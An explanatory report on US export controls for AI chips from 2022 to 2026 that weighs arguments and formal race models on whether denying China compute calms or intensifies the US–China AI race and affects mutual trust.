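# Effects of AI chip export controls on US–China race intensity and mutual trust

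## What are the chip controls, and what do "race" and "trust" mean here?

The chip controls are US rules that require a license to supply China with advanced AI chips, the tools for making them, or remote access to them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, and issued the first broad version on October 7, 2022. Since then the US government has tightened the controls several times, loosened them more than once, and declined to enforce one large part of them. By December 2026 their scope ranged from the memory inside chips to the customers of data centers in Malaysia.

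### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend, is a processor that does many thousands of multiplications and additions at once, whereas an ordinary processor does a few. Language models need this parallel arithmetic because a model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers together. To train a model, engineers feed it text, measure the error in its predictions, adjust every parameter slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

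The computing power this takes is usually called compute, and people count it in operations or in numbers of chips. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and in practice a training run might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations (somewhat less than outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023) would take one chip about 800 years and ten thousand chips about a month. Developers also need compute for experiments before a big run and for serving users afterwards, so a shortage hampers that work too.

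Compute is only one ingredient of a frontier model, a model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, getting the same capability from fewer operations, so a country with half the chips does not necessarily have models half as good.

Denying China advanced AI chips is possible because so few firms can make the hardware. Nvidia, a US company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest chip patterns. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, so Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nearly all of this memory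 comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Most of these firms are not American, but US export law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule can cover a foreign-made product if US technology or software was used to make it or the machines that produced it. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some US equipment, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

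### The rules in order

- October 2022: BIS required licenses to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment. A chip fell under the rule only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links.
- October 2023: BIS closed that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed and sorted chips by arithmetic speed and by speed per area of silicon. It also extended the license requirement to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory, which makes it more useful for running models than for training them.
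- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought in high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, including some from foreign makers. Alongside it BIS put 140 more firms, most of them Chinese, on its Entity List, a register of organizations that suppliers need a license to deal with.
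- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, with easier terms for favored countries, and it put the trained parameters of some closed models under control for the first time.
- April 2025: The Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20, which stopped sales to China.
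- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
- July and August 2025: The administration reversed itself on the H20 and agreed to license it, in return for 15 percent of the revenue.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government.
- January 2026: BIS wrote the H200 decision into its rules, moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
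- May 2026: BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need licenses.
- November 2026: BIS restricted the supply of chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, some license requirements for shipments to third countries lapsed in practice. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in places like Malaysia to get high-end chips without licenses, including Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in its May 2026 guidance that the license requirement for companies with Chinese parents predated the diffusion rule, so its promise not to enforce that rule had never covered them.

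### What the two rules of 2026 require

The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies, as does its nearest American rival, AMD's MI325X. Blackwell chips are well above the cutoff, and applications to sell them to China still face a presumption of denial.

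Under case-by-case review, BIS may approve exports that meet several conditions. The exporter must first certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test samples of the exported chips. The buyer must screen its own users, and BIS must receive in advance a list of remote customers from China and seven other places. The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau, so the presumption of denial still holds if a Chinese company wants the same chip for a data center in Malaysia. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result of the easier policy.

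The November rule deals with renting chips. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one outside China. This was legal because BIS's definition of an export did not cover it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Companies built businesses on these rentals. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed International put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

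The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has attached its new license requirement to the hardware, rather than declaring that renting out compute is an export. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing a "significant volume" of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A license is also required if a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Recommender systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use are exempt.

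The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data center or in several that work as a unit (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That equals about 760 H200s. On the same assumptions as before, a cluster of that size would need a little over a year for a run of 10^25 operations. So Chinese companies can still rent computing power for small models and experiments without a license, but they would need one for a frontier training run. BIS will review those applications case by case too, so how much the rule restricts Chinese companies will depend on decisions that nobody has seen yet.

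Three other parts of the rule matter less here. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to get advanced chips made at foreign factories. BIS also formally rescinded the diffusion rule, which it had abandoned a year and a half earlier.

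News accounts of the November rule differ, partly because the press release is dated November 15, BIS filed the text on November 16, and the rule took effect on publication on November 19. More seriously, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the new limits as applying to data centers in countries under arms embargo. Under the rule's text, the limits depend on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data center is.

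Congress may soon tighten the controls by statute. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures on chip exports to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By December 4 the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed had given it, though the plan was not yet law, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the measures would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, putting into statute what is now a presumption that BIS could drop by issuing another rule.

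### Race intensity and mutual trust

People argue about whether the chip controls make the AI race better or worse, often without saying what they would measure. In this report, race intensity means how much effort and risk each side accepts in order to finish first or avoid falling behind. The finish line is vague, and governments can race without agreeing on one. Effort can increase without risk increasing. A country that doubles its spending on data centers and keeps all its safety tests is trying harder without being more reckless, and recklessness is what matters for the danger of an accident with powerful AI. Race intensity is also different from the lead, which is how far one side's best AI is ahead of the other's in months or in capability.

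Race intensity has four visible signs. Spending is the easiest to follow and includes state funds for chipmaking and company investment in data centers. Release pace is the time between one frontier model and the next, and also the time a developer spends testing a finished model before releasing it. Skipped safety steps include shortened tests, missing safety reports and commitments that a company quietly drops. Official priorities appear in plans, speeches and budgets, for instance when a government that used to talk about managing AI begins to talk about winning.

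None of these four measures isolates the effect of the controls. AI companies in both countries race domestic rivals as well as foreign ones, and spending would have risen after 2022 under any export policy because AI products began to sell. Attributing a change to the controls requires evidence that it happened when the rules changed, that it was larger in the firms the rules hit hardest, or that decision-makers gave the controls as their reason on record. Skipped safety steps are the most informative of the four about safety, but they are also the hardest to observe because companies have strong reasons not to disclose them.

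Mutual trust means each government is confident that the other will keep an agreement and does not intend to use AI to subdue it. Here too, the two parts can change independently. Washington could believe that Beijing would honor a narrow deal, such as one on AI in nuclear command, and still believe that Beijing wants AI dominance.

To gauge trust, one can look at whether the two governments hold talks on AI, at what level, whether either side cancels them, and whether they keep the promises they make there. Sharing information is a stronger sign of trust, because a government that warns its rival about a dangerous failure in its own AI systems also reveals what those systems can do. Retaliation suggests less trust. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the November rule came out, days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump, China's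 commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced it.

These signs are ambiguous too. Governments that deeply distrust each other still hold talks, sometimes because of that distrust, and a threat of retaliation may be a bargaining move. The controls also make US intentions hard to read. In 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again within four months. BIS said the November 2026 rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. In remarks relayed by TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". A Chinese official could see this record as a settled plan to hold China down or as disagreement within the US government, and would probably put little trust in an American promise either way.

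Supporters of the controls argue that China will fall behind if it is short of compute, giving the United States time to be careful and Beijing a reason to negotiate. Critics argue that the shortage pushes China to build faster, more secretly and on its own chips, and that it erodes the trust any safety agreement would depend on.

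## Why do some expect denial to calm the race and others expect it to inflame it?

Most people on both sides of this debate accept that the chip controls leave Chinese developers short of compute. They disagree about how people in Beijing, Washington and the AI companies respond. Between them, they describe seven ways a chip shortage could change the race, three that would calm it and four that would inflame it.

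Two of the best-known advocates have money at stake. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Chinese ones. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, says frontier AI labs are encouraging Washington's export controls because they want protection from competition. Commercial interests don't make either man wrong, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence.

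### One leading power or two

Amodei made a case for denial in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, about a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, there would be two leading powers, and Amodei doubted that they would stay balanced, because China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and that lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI. Amodei concluded that well-enforced chip controls would determine which of these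 outcomes occurs.

Amodei thinks cheaper training doesn't weaken this argument, because companies spend whatever they save on training a stronger model. Smuggling might weaken it. Amodei thought that China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips, but that a million would be hard to hide. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is roughly a million chips if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

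The essay is about who ends up with power and barely discusses whether anyone would race less intensely. Amodei connected the two soon afterwards in an interview.

### Route 1: the United States feels less pressed

Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that if the two countries are evenly matched, each has good reason to keep pushing. Critics of any American law to limit the dangers of AI then object that China will jump ahead, an objection he called "absolutely correct". With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe. A country can get such a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but only holding the rival back leaves more time for care. Amodei added that the plan might prove futile.

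Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adopts the same argument as company policy. It warns that companies in a close race will release models without prudent testing and that governments will hesitate to regulate them. It proposes tighter controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The lead has to be long enough to allow a pause for safety. A six-month pause, for example, would use up all of a six-month lead. Gregory Allen, who studies AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, supports the controls. Yet in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he called a lead of more than a year or two unrealistic, even with extremely aggressive controls.

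The argument also requires the pressure to come from China. American developers race each other too, and a wider lead over China does not directly change that. Amodei answers that one law can bind every American company at once. The lead would remove the best argument against regulation, and Congress could then pass rules that slow the companies down. Longer testing periods, or binding safety rules whose sponsors cite the lead, would be evidence for this account. If testing periods kept shrinking as the lead grew, that would be strong evidence against it.

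### Route 2: China aims lower

Building the most advanced AI models takes more compute every year, but matching the previous year's best models takes less than it took to build them. A country short of chips might therefore settle for following. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that Chinese companies are concentrating on cheaper and less capable models. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the site that China will probably remain a "fast follower" if the United States keeps its advantage in compute.

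Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, expects China's compute shortage to get worse. He debated the policy with Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in the 2026 podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He estimated that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. He thought China might not have enough compute at home by 2027 or 2028 for a frontier training run of reasonable length, unless the United States sold it a lot.

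All this would reduce what China can build, but it might not reduce what China tries to build, and race intensity depends on the latter. A company that trains a small model because it has few chips may be as determined as ever. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which suggests he had not lowered his ambitions. Allen himself thinks the controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

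It is easiest to tell whether a Chinese company has lowered its aims when it gets a large new supply of chips. If it uses them to serve customers, it probably has, but if it goes straight into a frontier training run, it was only waiting for more chips.

### Route 3: China comes to the table

A wide enough gap might also persuade Beijing to negotiate. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies secure the supply of chips, block their adversaries' access, and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support them. He argued that the worst adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". His more recent *Policy on the AI Exponential* again proposes a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. It would make membership as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside clear. Anthropic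 also says that productive talks with China are most likely when the American lead is large.

Mallaby thinks the controls made cooperation less likely. He argues that in 2022 Washington could have treated the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states as the main danger and asked China to help contain it, on the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By targeting China, in his view, it lost the one partner it needed. McGuire replied that officials had considered joint management and thought it much riskier than a clear American lead. They also doubted that China would cooperate in good faith, because Beijing sees arms control as a tool the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

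McGuire's reply creates a problem for his own side, because if Beijing believes that arms control is how a stronger America defeats a weaker rival, a wider gap gives Beijing another reason to avoid it. McGuire does have a precedent for cooperation between enemies: the United States quietly worked with Moscow on coded locks that stop thieves from arming a nuclear weapon. But both countries wanted those locks for themselves, whoever was ahead. Amodei similarly doubted that a lead alone would be enough, telling ChinaTalk he thought two superpowers would restrain themselves only if they had compelling evidence that AI threatened them both.

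If tighter controls push Beijing to negotiate, as supporters argue, Beijing should propose talks or concede something on safety soon after the controls tighten. If it instead cancels talks or refuses to discuss safety until the controls are lifted, the evidence would favor the critics.

### Route 4: China reads denial as containment and tries harder

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind and confirms the first state's fears. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when neither side can tell defensive moves from offensive ones and attacking has the advantage over defending.

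AI chips meet the first condition rather well, because a chip that can train a model to design drugs can also train one to steer drones. Amodei says that he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance and that China should still benefit from AI in science and medicine. But BIS sorts chips by speed, so a Chinese official reading the rules can't tell whether they are aimed at China's military or its economy. Americans, in turn, have trouble telling whether China's AI developers are civilian or military. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy and a critic of the controls, describes the leading ones as civilian companies with few or no military ties. That can be true even though, as Anthropic points out, the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

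The second condition corresponds to the belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Triolo's case against the controls, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), centers on this belief. In Triolo's account, American officials deny China chips because they hold it, and Chinese officials conclude in response that they must not come second either. Each government then has a reason to direct its compute to one or two favored companies, which become targets. Neither side knows how close the other is to AGI, so a false alarm could lead to attacks on data centers, and might even lead Beijing to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Meanwhile, nobody can set worldwide rules for AI safety, because such rules would need China's participation.

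To build confidence, Triolo would first set up a channel for the two governments to discuss AGI and loosen controls on chips for running models. He would also admit Chinese companies to the Frontier Model Forum, the safety body of the leading American developers.

The argument has two weak points. First, China was already trying to replace foreign technology before the 2022 controls. Allen cites China's 2017 plan to reach a world-leading level in parts of AI by 2025, and an order to government agencies and many state companies to drop all foreign technology within three years. Second, the belief in a decisive advantage would persist even if BIS repealed every rule. Triolo himself suspects that officials in Beijing had not yet thought through what that belief implies.

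Chinese state media describe the controls as containment. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts accuse US officials of stretching the definition of national security. Such articles show what Beijing wants readers to think, which may also be what Beijing thinks. There would be better evidence that the controls inflame the race if Chinese spending jumped soon after new rules, if internal documents gave the rules as the reason, or if China eased its effort after the United States loosened its controls. When Washington offered the H200 in December 2025, Beijing discouraged state-linked firms from using it, according to The Cipher Brief. That response does not fit a simple spiral of fear, though a government that had watched Washington ban and then unban the H20 might well decline to depend on the next offer.

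### Route 5: Chinese chipmakers get a protected market

A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another local supplier. Its money pays for better local chips, and its engineers write software for them, which makes the chips more attractive to other customers. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that Huawei will invest more as its market expands, and will use its strong position in phones and other devices to sell data centers in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. It recommends letting American companies sell China highly capable chips, but not the very best.

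Huang makes much the same argument. Brussels Report quotes his complaint in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone "from 95% market share to 0%". EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he was still arguing in December 2026 that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Nvidia took in $17 billion from Chinese customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so he would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. His standing in Washington has also suffered. He resigned in November 2026 during a scandal and returned 11 days later. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026) reports that the scandal revived the debate over whether the United States does enough to keep its chips out of China.

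A protected market could inflame the race because it adds to Chinese effort and leaves the United States with less leverage over Chinese AI and less insight into it. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, defends the controls but conceded to The Cipher Brief that a technologically independent China "poses a greater risk of strategic surprise".

Supporters of the controls mostly answer that Chinese chips will catch up too slowly to matter. Amodei accepted in the ChinaTalk interview that they would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, which he called "an eternity" in AI. Supporters can also say that Beijing protects its chipmakers anyway. China has asked publicly owned computing centers to buy more than half their chips from domestic producers, according to Brussels Report. What Chinese companies buy when both American and Chinese chips are on sale would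 help test this argument. If they choose Nvidia whenever they can, the American controls are pushing them to Huawei, but if Beijing makes them buy Huawei regardless, the controls add little pressure.

### Route 6: scarcity rewards efficiency

Engineers who can't get more chips have a stronger incentive to do more with the ones they have. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, argues that by limiting China's access to chips the United States "has inadvertently spurred its innovation". On this view, the controls partly defeat their own purpose, because the innovation they spur keeps the United States from gaining the lead that was supposed to calm the race.

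Allen accepts that the shortage influenced which methods Chinese engineers worked on, but he has three objections to the larger claim. Every AI company was already pursuing efficiency because it saves money. China might be even further along with better chips. And since Nvidia could sell every chip it made, chips that didn't go to China went mostly to American companies. Anthropic adds that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute.

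Anthropic cites an estimate that, under tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. If capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, China would need a lead of roughly 21 months in methods to make up the difference. It would also have to keep those methods to itself, since American companies can apply anything Chinese companies publish to many more chips. So if scarcity did give Chinese companies an efficiency lead large enough to matter, they would have a reason to become more secretive.

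Faster efficiency gains in China than in the United States after 2022 would suggest that chip scarcity helped drive them, especially if they came from methods that better-supplied companies had not already found. If both countries improved at the same rate, scarcity probably contributed little.

### Route 7: a lead that will not last tempts the United States to hurry

Supporters of the controls often describe a lead as a head start to exploit before it runs out, rather than as time for testing. Allen writes that the controls have bought time "for the United States to win the race to AGI" and that there is none to waste. Anthropic warns that the window for locking in a lead may close. Mallaby recalls the head of a major AI lab telling him, two or three years before their 2026 debate, that slowing China down for three or four years would be enough because the race would be over by then.

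The case for racing while the controls hold depends on believing that AI will at some point improve itself so quickly that no follower can catch up, and that the controls will fail within a few years, through smuggling or better Chinese chips. Anyone who believes both will see every month of safety testing as a month lost from the limited time before the controls fail.

McGuire says that the Biden administration's policy never depended on an explosion of AI self-improvement, and that the aim was to stay as far ahead as possible for as long as possible. People with that aim have no deadline to meet. Mallaby doubts the explosion will happen because he expects law firms and other users to take a long time to put AI to work, however capable it becomes.

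What American companies do after the controls tighten would help settle whether denial calms or inflames the race. If they take longer to test their models, they are treating their lead as time to spare, but if they shorten their tests and talk about a closing window, they think they must act before the lead runs out.

### Why the dispute is about sizes

These routes can operate at the same time. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) describes two of them after the November 2026 rule: Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, while China pushed harder for self-reliance. The same rule can slow Chinese AI companies this year and strengthen Chinese chipmakers for the next decade. Formal models can show which combinations of effects are possible, but estimating the size of each effect requires empirical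 evidence.

Much depends on when the most powerful AI arrives. Amodei, Sanders and Triolo all expect China to build competitive chips eventually. Amodei puts the critical period between 2026 and 2030. If he is right, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the late 2030s will do so too late to affect the outcome. If Mallaby is right that AI will change the world only as fast as people can adopt it, China has time to catch up, and the United States will have given up Chinese cooperation for a temporary lead.

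## What do formal models of an AI race predict?

The best-known formal model of an AI race contains two quantities that chip controls could change: how far ahead the leader is, and how much the laggard fears the leader's victory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), which presents the model, appeared as a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. Researchers still build on it or dispute it when they develop newer models.

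Each team in the model has a fixed capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that this AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while a success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

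### Lead divided by enmity

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety s, the laggard can win only by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. So the laggard holds back as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

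The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it picks

s = min(1, Δ/e).

This agrees with the paper's formula, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates. The formula gives the safest of the possible outcomes. The teams could settle at a lower level of safety, anywhere down to Δ, if the leader expects the laggard to cut more corners than is good for the laggard.

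Armstrong and his colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the enmity of the team that is behind. If the United States is ahead, how careful American developers can be depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. That is close to Beijing's view of American intentions, which is one half of mutual trust.

Δ is easier to interpret as a fraction. Going from no safety to complete safety costs one unit of score, so Δ is the lead as a share of what complete safety costs. If complete precautions took ten months, a two-month lead would be Δ = 0.2. Here is what controls might do from that starting point, with invented numbers:

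| | Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Controls widen the lead and raise enmity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Laggard catches up, enmity stays | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 67% |

In general, export controls make the leader safer only if they widen its lead proportionally more than they raise enmity. Here they help at first because the lead grows by 50 percent and enmity by only 20 percent. Once enmity is at 0.6, the lead has to stay above 0.24 for the world to be safer than it was without controls. If the laggard builds its own chips and the resentment lasts, the controls eventually do harm. Whether they were worth it then depends on whether the most powerful AI arrives while the lead is wide or after it has shrunk.

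Enmity has no effect if the lead is long enough. In Amodei's example, the leader is two years ahead and uses six months of that lead for safety. This makes Δ equal to 4, so the leader can choose complete safety however strong the enmity is. The trade-off in the table applies only when the lead is too short for full precautions.

With more than two teams, Δ is the leader's margin over the runner-up. If the runner-up is another American company, holding back a Chinese company in third place doesn't change Δ. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a domestic race among three labs with no foreign rival. The labs go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, with a 4 percent chance. One lab slowing down by itself achieves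 much less. These results depend on assumptions Gan calls illustrative, but they support Amodei's view that the United States would need a law binding all its companies to make use of a lead.

### A wider lead can make the laggard gamble

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when two countries would each benefit from pausing work on superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. Each country either pauses until its AI is as safe as possible, or races and accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The country with the larger capability is more likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe, in which control of AI is lost, is worth −C to both countries, where C can be greater than 1. In Armstrong's model, a disaster is worth 0, no worse than losing to a rival at the highest enmity.

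In the model, each country prefers to pause when C is above a certain threshold. As the frontrunner's advantage grows, its threshold falls, because it will probably win without taking risks. The laggard's threshold rises, because it has little chance of winning safely anyway, and racing can multiply that small chance of winning.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country's decision to pause depends partly on C, the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the benefit of a safe win. Suppose the winner takes everything, capability mostly decides who wins (σ = 0.1), and C is 3. At parity, a country will pause alongside a rival that pauses if C is at least about 1.6, but will pause while its rival races only if C is at least about 8.9. Each country will therefore pause if it trusts the other to do so. If one country has a lead of 0.2, it pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races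 because it would join the pause only if C were at least 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

Whether the lead has made the world safer depends on what the two countries would have done at parity. In this model, a mutual race carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and a mutual pause carries none. If the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, the chance is about 6 percent, and it falls below half a percent with a lead of 0.5. So a lead is a good substitute for an agreement if the frontrunner pauses, but it can also prevent an agreement that two equal countries would have kept. Anthropic's expectation that a large American lead favors talks holds in the model only if Beijing fears catastrophe enough. If C is above about 4.2, the laggard would join a pause however far behind it was.

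*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds, unlike some other models, that a laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the laggard is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. If that is right, controls harsh enough to keep China weak would also keep it cautious. Milder controls would reliably keep it cautious only if hostility stayed moderate.

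### When the size of the disaster drops out

Most people would expect both sides to become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails near the end of a race, when each side has to decide whether to deploy before the other does. Let V be the value of the AI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of disaster, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the value that goes to the loser. Then

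deploying first is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and coming second is worth SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines because everyone suffers equally, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country prefers to deploy when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). With I = 1, π = 0.5 and S = 0, that threshold is V = 2. If D is 10, however, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 12. Between 2 and 12, both sides would rather deploy than let the other go first, even though they expect to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling D to 20 raises its upper end to 22 and leaves the lower end at 2.

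The two countries in Tan's model are equally capable, so the model can't show how the size of a lead affects the race. Controls could still matter by changing S. If China expects a quarter of the value of a safe American AI, it prefers to go first only once V reaches 4, compared with 2 if it expects nothing. The benefit-sharing in Amodei's proposed coalition would therefore give members less reason to rush, while a country that expects permanent exclusion has more.

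A government that considers itself more careful than its rival has an additional reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the two safety probabilities, so in this case a larger potential disaster speeds up deployment. If D is 10 and each government thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 45 percent, the value at which it prefers to go first drops from 2 to 1. Both governments can hold this belief at once, and secrecy would make it hard for either to correct.

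Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that if one country doesn't deploy now, its rival will. If waiting led the rival to wait as well, it would spare both sides the risk for a while, and the size of the disaster would again affect the decision to deploy. Tan contrasts this result with an earlier RAND model in which the countries choose before the race starts, and cooperation can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

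### Is it safer to know how strong the rival is?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, danger tends to rise as teams know more about capabilities. A leader that learns its rival is close behind lowers its safety to stay ahead. The model compares three cases, in which teams know no one's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. It draws capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and a high µ means that capability matters more than cutting corners on safety. With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ of 1.5, the formulas give a 25 percent chance of disaster when teams know no one's capability, 50 percent when they know only their own, and 52 percent when they know everyone's.

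Full ignorance is always the safest case, but keeping secrets from a rival can't produce it, because each team still knows its own strength. At most, secrecy moves the teams from public to private knowledge, which can raise or lower the risk. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent under private knowledge and 67 percent under public. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain why in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. In their model, public information is less risky than private, except in very decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely.

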